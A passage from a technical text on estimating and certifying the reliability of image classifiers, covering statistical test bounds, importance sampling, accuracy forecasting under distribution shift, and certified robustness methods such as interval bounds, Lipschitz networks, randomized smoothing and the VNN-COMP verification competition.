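In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that its fatality rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

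That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. If deaths do occur, estimating their rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. The standard deviation of a count of x deaths is about √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x of the count, which falls to 0.2 when x is 96. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same fleet. If the fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

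Claims about more common events take far less driving to support. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough for the corresponding claim. The figure of 96 events also applies to classifiers, so a developer needs about 96,000 labelled images to estimate an error rate of about 0.1% to within 20%.

Driverless fleets have since covered distances that once looked impractical. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars were in about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58. The company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone. These crash figures also don't give the error rate of the classifiers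 inside the cars, because a car can misread many signs without crashing.

In their calculation, Kalra and Paddock deliberately ignore everything about a car except its mileage. A researcher who later reworked the problem objected, in a message to a system safety mailing list titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that every developer starts with some evidence, and that the value of failure-free driving depends heavily on how much confidence the developer could justify beforehand. Suppose two developers each think that their classifier either almost never fails or fails on 0.1% of images. One has good evidence from design reviews and earlier tests and gives the first possibility a 90% chance, while the other gives it 10%. After 3,000 error-free tests, Bayes' rule raises these figures to over 99% and about 69%. The same test result therefore justifies different degrees of trust, and a 95% bound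 is not a 95% probability that the error rate lies below it.

### When the 3/n rule fails

The rule assumes that the test images are drawn in the same way as the images in use, so a bound calculated from summer photographs doesn't apply in winter. Even a representative sample can contain too few cases of a rare condition. If 2% of the photographs in use show rain at night, a sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of them. Even if the classifier gets all 60 right, that only supports an error rate below 5% in those conditions.

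The images must also be independent of each other. If the 3,000 photographs are video frames from 30 drives, each drive may show the same few signs a hundred times. In the extreme case, where the classifier gets either all the frames from a drive right or all of them wrong, the maker in effect has only 30 tests and a bound of about 10%.

Using the test results to improve the classifier also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions that all have a true error rate of 1%, tests them on the same 1,000 images and keeps the best. If the versions err independently, the best one will typically make about 5 errors on the test instead of 10. Real versions share many errors, so the effect is smaller. A worse mistake is to find three errors, train on those images until the classifier gets them right, and then report "no errors in 3,000 tests".

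Finally, the system must stay the same, so a bound for one version doesn't carry over to a retrained one. Fleet statistics rarely meet this condition. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for firm conclusions about any one. The pooled data describe the service's record well, but a claim about the newest release needs separate evidence.

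### Sampling rare failures on purpose

If a developer knows which conditions cause trouble, random testing wastes most of its images on easy cases. Importance sampling tests more of the difficult cases and then corrects for having done so. The estimate is

error rate ≈ (1/n) × sum of the weights of all errors

where an image's weight is its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test.

Suppose dense fog appears in one photograph in 1,000, and the sign reader misreads 20% of foggy signs. Fog then adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random sample of 10,000 photographs would contain about ten foggy ones and two errors in fog, too few for a good estimate. Instead, the maker tests 1,000 photographs, half of them foggy, and finds 100 errors in fog. Each error is weighted by fog's share of photographs in use divided by its share in the test, which is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002,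 so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.02%. The standard error is about a tenth of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 550,000 photographs for the same precision.

This precision applies only to the errors caused by fog. The 500 clear photographs each have a weight of about 2, so one error among them would add 0.2 percentage points, ten times the contribution of fog. Even if the maker finds no errors there, the error rate in clear weather could still be as high as 0.6% under the 3/n rule. The maker also has to know how common fog is. If fog appears in one photograph in 300 instead of one in 1,000, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than three.

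A simulator can generate as many rare cases as needed, and a program can search them in stages. It might generate 1,000 random road scenes and keep the 100 in which the correct label has the smallest lead over the closest alternative. It then generates 1,000 variations of those scenes, accepting only variations whose lead is no larger than the largest among the 100, and again keeps the 100 with the smallest leads. Each round keeps a tenth of the scenes, so if it takes six rounds to reach actual errors, the error rate in the simulated world is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the search has used thousands of runs instead of millions. The method relies on the lead shrinking gradually as a scene gets closer to failure, so it can miss an isolated group of scenes that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

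Waymo has used simulation to study deaths because its cars have driven too few miles to measure a death rate directly. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Every case in such a test is relevant to deaths, but because the cases all come from human drivers, the test can't reveal a kind of crash that only the software would cause. Its results also apply to real roads only to the extent that the simulated cameras and cars behave like real ones.

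### How many nearby changes cause an error

The same methods can estimate how often small changes to one image will cause an error. For an image x with correct label y, the quantity of interest is

failure share = probability that the label of x + δ is not y

where δ is a random change, such as camera noise of a stated strength. Researchers call a classifier probabilistically robust on an image if this share is below some small limit. It differs from robustness to the worst change, which requires that no change within the budget causes an error.

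The two can differ greatly. In the linear example given earlier, random changes almost never altered the label, although an attacker could alter it easily. That classifier would be extremely reliable under camera noise, which isn't chosen to cause errors. The result also depends on how often the tester draws each change, as with the random poses of 3D models.

Measuring a small failure share takes many runs, since 3,000 error-free changes to an image again support only the claim that the share is below 0.1%. Doing this for 1,000 images takes 3 million runs. Randomized smoothing, a proof method explained in the next section, also takes many runs because it classifies many noisy copies of each image. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used 2,000 copies per ImageNet photograph, 1,950 of them to check that no small change could alter the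 label. They replaced these 1,950 runs with a single one by accepting a weaker guarantee. The single-run check may sometimes approve an altered image whose label has changed, but on average over future images this happens at most 5% of the time. In their test, the rate was 2.29%.

Statisticians call such a guarantee marginal, as opposed to a pointwise guarantee about one image. A marginal guarantee requires that the images used to set up the check come from the same mix as future images before any alteration. It also doesn't hold separately for each class or subgroup, so most of the wrong approvals could involve a single type of sign.

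### Forecasting accuracy in new conditions

None of these methods gives an error rate for a mix of images that the developer has not sampled. A sign reader's maker may have tested it thoroughly in one country and want to know its accuracy in another. One approach uses a regularity across many classifiers. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models on ordinary test data and on data from changed conditions. They converted each accuracy with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard bell curve below which that share of the curve lies. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. For many pairs of test sets, the results lay close to a straight line:

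Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b

For ImageNetV2, the repeat of the original ImageNet collection, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. The figure was 99.0% for fog added to CIFAR-10 images and 98.4% for satellite photographs from later years. Models fell on the same line whether their designs were old or new, their training long or short, and their training sets large or small.

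*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a slope of a = 0.946 and an intercept of b = −0.309 for ImageNetV2. A model with an ordinary accuracy of 76% has a probit value of 0.706, so the line predicts a probit value of 0.359 on ImageNetV2, or an accuracy of 64%. The forecast is useful to a developer who has already tested several older versions in the new conditions and wants to estimate the next version's accuracy. But it can't distinguish between models with the same ordinary accuracy. The fifty networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained would all have received nearly the same forecast for pixelated images, although their true accuracies differed by several points.

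Miller and colleagues also found changed conditions in which accuracy on familiar data had no linear relationship with accuracy on new data. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides, classifiers have to recognise tumours in slides from a hospital that supplied no training data. The hospitals stained and scanned their slides differently. Among models that were right on 95% of slides from the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so accuracy at the familiar hospitals didn't indicate which models would do well at the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Varying the training images more strongly reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

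### Forecasts without new labels

To draw the line, a developer needs correct labels for the new images. Baek and colleagues found a way around this by measuring agreement, the share of images to which two models give the same label. When accuracies lay on a line, agreements between pairs of neural networks did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. The method is short:

1. Measure how often each pair of models agrees on ordinary images and on unlabelled images from the new conditions.
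2. Convert these figures with the probit function and fit a line through them.
3. Put each model's ordinary accuracy into the equation of this line to forecast its new accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 images with simulated snow, the agreement line gives a forecast of 84.0% for a model with an ordinary accuracy of 95%. The line through the true accuracies gives 83.3%. The developer can use copies saved at different points in one training run instead of a large collection of models, though they work slightly less well. The results below come from a refined version of the method that also uses each model's own agreements in the new conditions.

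Other methods forecast accuracy from the model's confidence scores. The simplest uses the average confidence as the forecast, which would have been far too high for the Air Force program described in the previous section. A more careful method, thresholded confidence, uses ordinary test images to set a cutoff. If the model is right on 90% of those images, the developer finds the confidence that 90% of them exceed, perhaps 0.6. If only 75% of the new images exceed 0.6, the forecast is 75%.

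Baek and colleagues compared the methods on data whose labels they knew. The table gives the average distance between forecast and true accuracy, in percentage points:

| New data | Agreement line | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, a repeat of CIFAR-10 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another repeat | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 66.2 |
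| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.78 | 4.47 |
| Later satellite photographs | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 |
| Wildlife photographs from new camera sites | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 |

On the tissue slides and the wildlife photographs, agreements did not lie on a line, which the developer could have seen without any labels. This warning is the main advantage of the agreement method over thresholded confidence, which did about as well on the easier data but gave no sign that it was failing on the hard data.

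### Accuracy on the wrong line

A line can also slope downwards, so that models with better test results do worse in new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this effect with more than 400 models that classified satellite photographs. They chose training images in which the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5. Among models trained until they reproduced every label, including the wrong ones, those with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on photographs without the misleading pattern. The relationship was positive for models trained on clean labels, and positive but weaker for models trained on the corrupted labels without memorising all of them.

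To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use features that are irrelevant to the correct one. Suppose a linear classifier gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 0.1, the correct label scores 1 higher than the wrong one, and new conditions move every irrelevant feature by 0.5 in the harmful direction. With 10 such features, the lead falls by 0.5 and the classifier still chooses the correct label, but with 100 it falls by 5 and the classifier chooses the wrong one. Sanyal and colleagues proved that, under conditions like these, a linear classifier's chance of error approaches certainty as the number of irrelevant features grows. In their simulations with wrong labels, more training data raised accuracy in the training conditions but lowered it in new ones, because larger datasets contained more wrong labels to memorise.

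The satellite experiment shows that the reversal is possible, but not how common it is, because corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5 is extreme. Misleading clues can spoil forecasts even when the labels are correct. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that such clues bend the line into a moon shape and that agreement between models is then higher than accuracy, presumably because models that rely on the same clue make the same mistakes. In that case, a forecast based on agreement would be too optimistic.

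### Evaluations from 2025

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison, covering ten forecasting methods, 29 sets of new data and 1,444 trained models. They counted a method as effective on a set if its rank correlation exceeded 0.7, where 1 means the method put the models in the right order of accuracy and −1 means it reversed the order. Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, the kind of data on which researchers had most often tested such methods, but none was effective on the wildlife photographs.

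Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods generally fail on natural changes, but the best methods were effective on most of the 29 sets, agreement on 20 and thresholded confidence on 19. Agreement also worked on both text collections, with correlations of 0.81 for product reviews and 0.82 for online comments. But it failed badly on some medical images, with correlations of −0.64 for tissue slides from a new hospital and −0.53 for chest X-rays of women who were ill. In these cases, a hospital that picked the model with the best forecast would have tended to pick a bad one.

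The forecasting methods did worst on subgroups where a clue misled the model. In one collection of portraits, most blond people were women, and models confidently labelled blond men as not blond. Forecasts based on confidence can't detect such errors. The methods worked about as well as usual when Yu and colleagues divided another collection by type of object, with no misleading clue.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *ALSA* (2025) introduces a method with two versions. On CIFAR-10.2, the better version had an average estimation error of 0.61 points, compared with 4.59 for thresholded confidence. On corrupted images, both versions did worse than thresholded confidence, with errors of 5.09 and 4.18 points compared with 2.28. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) also found that methods adapted from related tasks were sometimes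 very accurate and sometimes badly wrong.

Average error also gives equal weight to forecasts that are too high and too low, although a forecast that is too high is more likely to lead people to use an unsafe classifier. *ODD* (2025) therefore also counts how often a forecast is no higher than the true accuracy. Its method gives closer forecasts than an earlier one, Dis², but more of them are too high.

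A developer who can get labels for even a modest random sample of new images should usually do so. If the true accuracy is about 75%, 200 labelled images give a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way, and 1,000 give about 2.7. Forecasts made without labels are often closer than that, but they can be off by 12 points without warning, whereas a random sample has a known margin of error. Such forecasts are most useful for screening many new sites or cameras to decide where to spend the labelling budget.

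### Which errors each method makes foreseeable

Most of these methods forecast how often errors will occur, and they differ in what the developer has to know first:

| Method | In kind | In rate | In the instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | Only kinds that turn up in the sample | Yes, for the same mix of inputs | No |
| Importance sampling and simulation | Mostly kinds that someone built into the test | Yes, if their frequency in use is known | No |
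| Random changes to an image | Only the changes tried | Yes, for that image | Partly, by identifying fragile images |
| Accuracy and agreement lines | No | Roughly, and not for every condition | No |
| Confidence-based forecasts | No | Roughly, and without a warning when they fail | Weakly, through each image's confidence |

Timing also limits these forecasts. The agreement line and the confidence methods need images from the new conditions, so the maker of a sign reader cannot use them for snow until after the first day of snow. Testing random changes to a photograph can show that it is fragile only after the camera has taken it, and a car moving at 30 metres a second has no time for 3,000 runs of the classifier.

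## Proving that a class of changes cannot alter the label

For some sets of changes, a developer can prove that no change in the set will alter the label a classifier gives a particular image. Researchers call such a proof a certificate. Testing thousands of random changes can show that those that alter the label are rare, but not that there are none.

Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because it counts only correctly labelled images with a certificate. A gap between them can mean that the attack was too weak or the proof method too crude.

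*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called AD-CERT. The network labelled 79.21% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 2/255, AutoAttack left 68.39% correct, and a proof program certified 65.08%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 65.08% and 68.39%. The gap is 331 of the 10,000 test images, for which AutoAttack found no harmful change and the program found no proof that none exists.

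The gap can be much wider. The same researchers had another network of the same design that did better under AutoAttack, at 72.41%, but they could not certify any of the first ten images they tried within the limit of 1,000 seconds each. Even so, that network may well be the more robust of the two.

### Interval bounds

The simplest proof method replaces each number in the calculation with a range. Take a toy classifier with two inputs and two neurons:

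a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

lead = a − b − 0.45

As before, the label changes if the correct label's lead falls below 0. When x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, a is 1.0, b is 0.2 and the lead is 0.35. Now suppose x₁ and x₂ can each change by up to 0.1.

1. The inputs range from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.3 to 0.5.
2. The smallest possible sum is 0.8 and the largest is 1.2, so a lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so b lies between 0 and 0.4.
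3. The lead is at least 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05.

The bound is below 0, so the method can't certify this input, even though no allowed change alters the label. The calculation combined the smallest a, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the largest b, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and x₁ can't have both values at once. Over this range the lead is 2x₂ − 0.45, which is at least 0.15. Interval bounds don't account for such dependencies between neurons, and the ranges usually widen from layer to layer.

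One remedy is to split the problem. If x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.6, the same steps give a lead of at least 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.05. If it lies between 0.6 and 0.7, they give 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.45 = 0.05. The lead is positive in both halves, so the label cannot change anywhere in the range. Modern proof programs, called verifiers, combine this splitting with bounds that account for some of the connections. On large networks, they usually split by whether a neuron's output is zero or positive, instead of by input. A verifier that keeps splitting will eventually settle every case, but the number of pieces can double with each split, so this may take too long to be practical.

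Developers can also train a network so that proofs about it are easier to find. AD-CERT does this with a loss in two parts:

loss = (1 − α) × mismatch with a teacher + α × worst-case loss from interval bounds

The teacher is a network trained on adversarial examples. One part of the loss trains the new network, when given an attacked image, to match the teacher's confidences for the original. The other part penalises ranges wide enough to allow a wrong label. When Melis and colleagues lowered α on TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels, clean accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. Oddly, training with tighter bounds tends to give worse results than training with crude interval bounds. One explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss change abruptly, which makes it harder to minimise.

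### Lipschitz bounds

Another approach is to limit how fast the scores can change. If the lead can fall by at most K for each unit of l-2 distance, no change smaller than

radius = lead / K

can alter the label. The smallest valid K is called the Lipschitz constant.

A developer can find a valid K for a network by multiplying together the largest stretching factor of each layer. In the toy classifier, the layer that computes the sum and the difference stretches every distance by √2. The zero cut-off never increases a distance, and the last step stretches by at most √2 again. So K = √2 × √2 = 2, and the radius is 0.35/2 = 0.175. The radius is exact here, since the label changes when x₂ drops by 0.175, from 0.4 to 0.225. It also includes the case where the interval method failed, because moving both inputs by 0.1 gives a distance of only 0.141.

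In most networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is far higher than the network's true constant, K. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true K is 1, but the product is 4. Five such pairs give a product of 1,024, which makes the certified radius 1,024 times smaller than the true K would allow.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built *LipNeXt* from steps that never increase the distance between two inputs. Its matrices are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Keeping matrices orthogonal during training used to take so much computation that such networks stayed small. Hu and colleagues update each matrix in a way that keeps it nearly orthogonal, then remove the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. They also replaced convolution with plain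 shifts, because they proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if all it does is shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. These choices let them train networks with one to two billion weights. The certificate needs only the scores from one ordinary run of the network.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, works with any classifier, even one whose weights are secret. The program adds random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and outputs the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the share of noisy copies that get the top label, and p₂ the share that get the runner-up, no change smaller than

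radius = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

in l-2 distance can alter the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the probit function from the previous section.

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the probit values are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. The formula works because noisy copies of two nearby images largely overlap, so the vote can't change abruptly. If the top label's share is p, moving the image by a distance r can't lower it below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). For r = 0.5, the top label could fall from 0.9 to 0.61 and the runner-up could rise from 0.1 to 0.39. At r = 0.64 both could reach 0.5, so the label is no longer guaranteed to stay the same.

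A radius of 0.64 sounds generous next to 8/255, but the two use different norms. It would cover a change of 163 brightness steps to a single colour value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and spread evenly over them the same distance is

0.64 × 255 / √150,528 ≈ 0.42

brightness steps each. Ordinary image files store whole steps, so an attacker limited to this radius could change about 18% of the values by one step and would have to leave the rest alone.

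Nobody can compute p₁ exactly, so the program estimates it by sampling. With the numbers of copies that Zargarbashi and colleagues used for ImageNet, the procedure is:

1. Classify 50 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Classify 1,950 fresh copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the label's true share, allowing, say, a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.
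4. If the bound is above 0.5, certify a radius of σ × Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, issue no certificate.

The last step cautiously treats all the other copies as having the same rival label. If 1,755 of the 1,950 copies get the top label, the observed share is 0.9 and the bound is about 0.877. Using the bound instead of the observed share reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.58.

Sampling leaves a small chance of a wrong certificate. For up to one image in a thousand on average, the sampled noise happens to make the bound too high, and the program may then certify a radius within which some change does alter the label. A developer can reduce this chance by accepting smaller radii or classifying more copies.

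The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 1,950 copies agree, the bound is 0.9965 and the radius is 2.69σ, which is 0.67 for σ = 0.25 and 1.35 for σ = 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 67.1% to 57.3%. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so a product that runs the underlying network once per image doesn't have it.

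### Clean and certified accuracy in 2026

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for six networks that Kaulen trained to supply the competition with hard problems. The table compares the better-certified network for each budget with AD-CERT and LipNeXt. The LipNeXt networks for CIFAR-10 were trained with extra images from an image generator.

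| Images | Largest change | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 2/255 | Competition network | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | Competition network | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
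| TinyImageNet | l-infinity, 1/255 | Competition network | 41.89% | 28.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | l-2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | l-2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | l-2, 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The l-2 rows look better partly because the changes are smaller. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2 steps covers an l-2 distance of about 111/255, so a certificate at 108/255 protects against moving every value by slightly less than 2 steps. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 108/255 is 55.8%, about ten points below the competition network's, though its certificate also covers larger changes concentrated on a few values.

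Making a network certifiable can greatly reduce its accuracy on unaltered images. AD-CERT's teacher for 8/255 labelled 73.55% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the certifiable network labelled only 53.69% correctly. Their accuracies under AutoAttack were much closer, at 41.99% and 36.69%. A developer who adopted the certifiable network would therefore get proofs about rare errors but many more errors in everyday use. SortNet, a specialised design, reached a higher certified accuracy than the AD-CERT network at this budget, 40.39%, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%.

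On ImageNet, smoothing still certifies more images than LipNeXt but takes far more computation. At a radius of about 36/255, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 56.08% for smoothing with 2,000 runs per image, while LipNeXt reaches 41.2% with one run.

Verifiers' limits also lower certified accuracy. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN, which later won the competition, 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks, and it ran out of time on 2,994. The worst case was a wider CIFAR-10 network, not shown in the table, with a clean accuracy of 85.37%. The verifier certified 60.28% of its images and failed to settle another 14.33%. If it settled the rest correctly, the network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, so it might be the most robust of the six or well behind the narrower network.

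In each problem of the competition, a verifier has to prove a statement about a network or find an input that violates it, within a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 competition had thirteen verifiers and 30 sets. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers had built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of 60 problems that Kaulen drew from his networks, many of them deliberately hard.

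Most of these networks are small. One set of problems uses two vision transformers, a type of network common in current image models, but its designers shrank them to about 70,000 weights each because vision transformers are hard to verify. The LipNeXt networks for ImageNet are more than ten thousand times larger, but only because their designers left out the components that are hard to bound. Randomized smoothing is usually the only option for an ordinary large classifier.

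### Rotations, patches and text

A rotation depends on a single number, the angle. To certify a classifier against rotations, a developer can divide the range of angles into short intervals, find the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes within each interval, and give those ranges to a verifier. This covers every angle in the range, whereas a grid of test angles can miss failures because the angles at which classifiers fail are often scattered.

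The pieces have to be extremely short. When the picture turns by 0.1 degrees, a pixel 100 pixels from the centre moves by 0.17 pixels. If it lies at an edge where neighbouring pixels differ by 100 brightness steps, its value can change by about 17 steps, more than twice the usual limit of 8. The verifier also has to allow for every pixel taking its worst value independently, although a real rotation moves them all together.

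In MetaRoom, one of the competition's sets of problems, the networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object, and the allowed changes are tiny camera movements, such as a turn of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. The best verifiers settled 99 of the 100 problems, with 93 proofs and 6 counterexamples. Covering turns of up to 30 degrees either way, in pieces as small as MetaRoom's turns, would take 120,000 pieces per image, so a fine grid of test angles remains the practical choice for the shoe classifier on its conveyor belt.

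Stickers suit proofs better. Here the attacker may change everything inside one small square, wherever it lies, but nothing outside it. The developer chooses a set of masks so that every possible position of the square lies completely under at least one of them, and classifies the image under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that means 630 pairs. If the label is correct under every pair and every single mask, the program can recover it from any version with a sticker:

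1. Classify the image under each mask alone. If all the labels agree, output that label. At least one mask hides the sticker, so the shared label is the correct one.
2. If some masks give a different label from the rest, add every possible second mask to each of them. Output the label of a mask whose result stays the same throughout.

If the first mask misses the sticker, the classifier may give a wrong label, but adding a second mask that hides the sticker restores the right one. At least one second mask will therefore change any wrong label.

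This guarantee assumes that the original image is clean. In use, an incoming picture may already carry a sticker, and Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify a picture whose sticker has changed the label. Their method tests combinations of up to four masks to allow for a sticker already there. For patches of 16 pixels, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet pictures altered in this way, while an earlier leading method certified none. The proof assumes at most one patch of the stated size, so it would not cover two stickers on a speed-limit sign.

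One of the competition's problem sets for text starts with a sentence and many rewordings of it. A language model turns each version into 30 numbers, and the verifier checks whether the label stays the same throughout a box drawn around all of these points. The two best verifiers settled all 1,080 problems, but 662 of the answers were counterexamples, which are points in the box that get a different label. Some counterexamples may pose no real danger because they don't match any sentence that someone could write. Even when the verifier proves that the label cannot change within the box, some rewordings may fall outside it.

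### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only its stated set of changes, and harmless-looking changes can easily fall outside that set. Brightening a 224 by 224 photograph by one step in every colour value moves it an l-2 distance of 1.52, more than twice the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example. The sign reader's maker could therefore hold a valid certificate for a photograph but have no guarantee for the same scene in brighter sunlight.

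Each certificate also applies to only one image. A certified accuracy of 65% on test images is an estimate for future images of the same mix, and it may not hold for a different mix, such as images taken in snow. A program can compute a new certificate when an image arrives, because it doesn't need the correct label. If certification succeeds, an attacker who altered the image within the budget can't have changed its label. LipNeXt is fast enough to check images as they arrive, but a verifier that takes minutes per image is too slow.

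A certified label can be wrong. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified the labels of 70.06% of the photographs, but only 56.08% of all the photographs were both certified and correctly labelled, so about one in five certificates guaranteed that a wrong label would stay the same.

A change that cannot alter a classifier's label can still alter its confidence. Confidence in the label "30" might fall from 0.99 to 0.5, which matters if the car acts only on confident readings. In *CalCErt*, Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026) tried to bound how far confidence can drift from accuracy under small changes to medical images. But they estimated the rate of change from the gradient at each image, which is an approximation, not a proof. Their bound held for 90% to 99% of the confidence ranges they checked on familiar kinds of data, but for as few as 23% on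 less familiar data with one network. A developer should therefore check how a "certificate" was derived before relying on it.

Dhar and colleagues propose a network of blocks that each at most double a distance, and they compute certificates on the basis that a stack of these blocks also at most doubles it. The limit on each block doesn't guarantee this, since two blocks that each double a distance can together quadruple it. The certificates would need a further argument about how the blocks combine.

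Software that implements a correct method can still have bugs. Eight of the thirteen verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and Vibecheck had none. Another verifier had 955, largely because of a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. Some of the competition's problems contain hidden counterexamples so that organisers can catch a verifier that "proves" something false. Ladner and colleagues hope that competitors will eventually have to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

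Rounding creates another gap. Many verifiers model the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round at every step, and two computers may round differently. If the proof guarantees a lead of at least 0.000001, the chip in a car might still compute a lead slightly below zero. The organisers had to specify the software version and processor type for checking counterexamples, and they treat violations smaller than 0.0001 as a separate category. A developer can guard against rounding by requiring the proven lead to exceed a safety margin, and against software faults by running a second verifier written by other people.

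### Ending the cycle of attack and defence

Researchers who work on certificates accept most of these limits but reply that a narrow guarantee is still permanent. Dhar and colleagues describe the alternative as a "cat-and-mouse" cycle, in which each new defence looks strong until someone designs an attack for it. A better attack can lower AD-CERT's 68.39%. But if the proofs are sound, no attack can push it below 65.08% on the same images with the same budget, so the maker doesn't have to guess how inventive future attackers will be.

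A proof covers every change within its budget, which is a real advantage over a defence that has only survived testing, but attackers can still go outside that budget. Whether the guarantee justifies the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on how well the certified set matches the changes that matter in use. The maker of a sign reader can state the size of small stickers and certify against them, but has no comparable description of what fog does to an image. Researchers can train a generator to imitate a change and then certify over its outputs, as in the competition's set for slanted handwritten digits, but the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

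Proofs are most useful when a few numbers describe the whole situation. The competition still includes a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They have five inputs describing the state of the aircraft and five possible outputs. A proof can cover a whole region of flight situations instead of the surroundings of one recorded example. When researchers first checked these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds for each, proving 139 statements and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

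## Reducing failures through training and design

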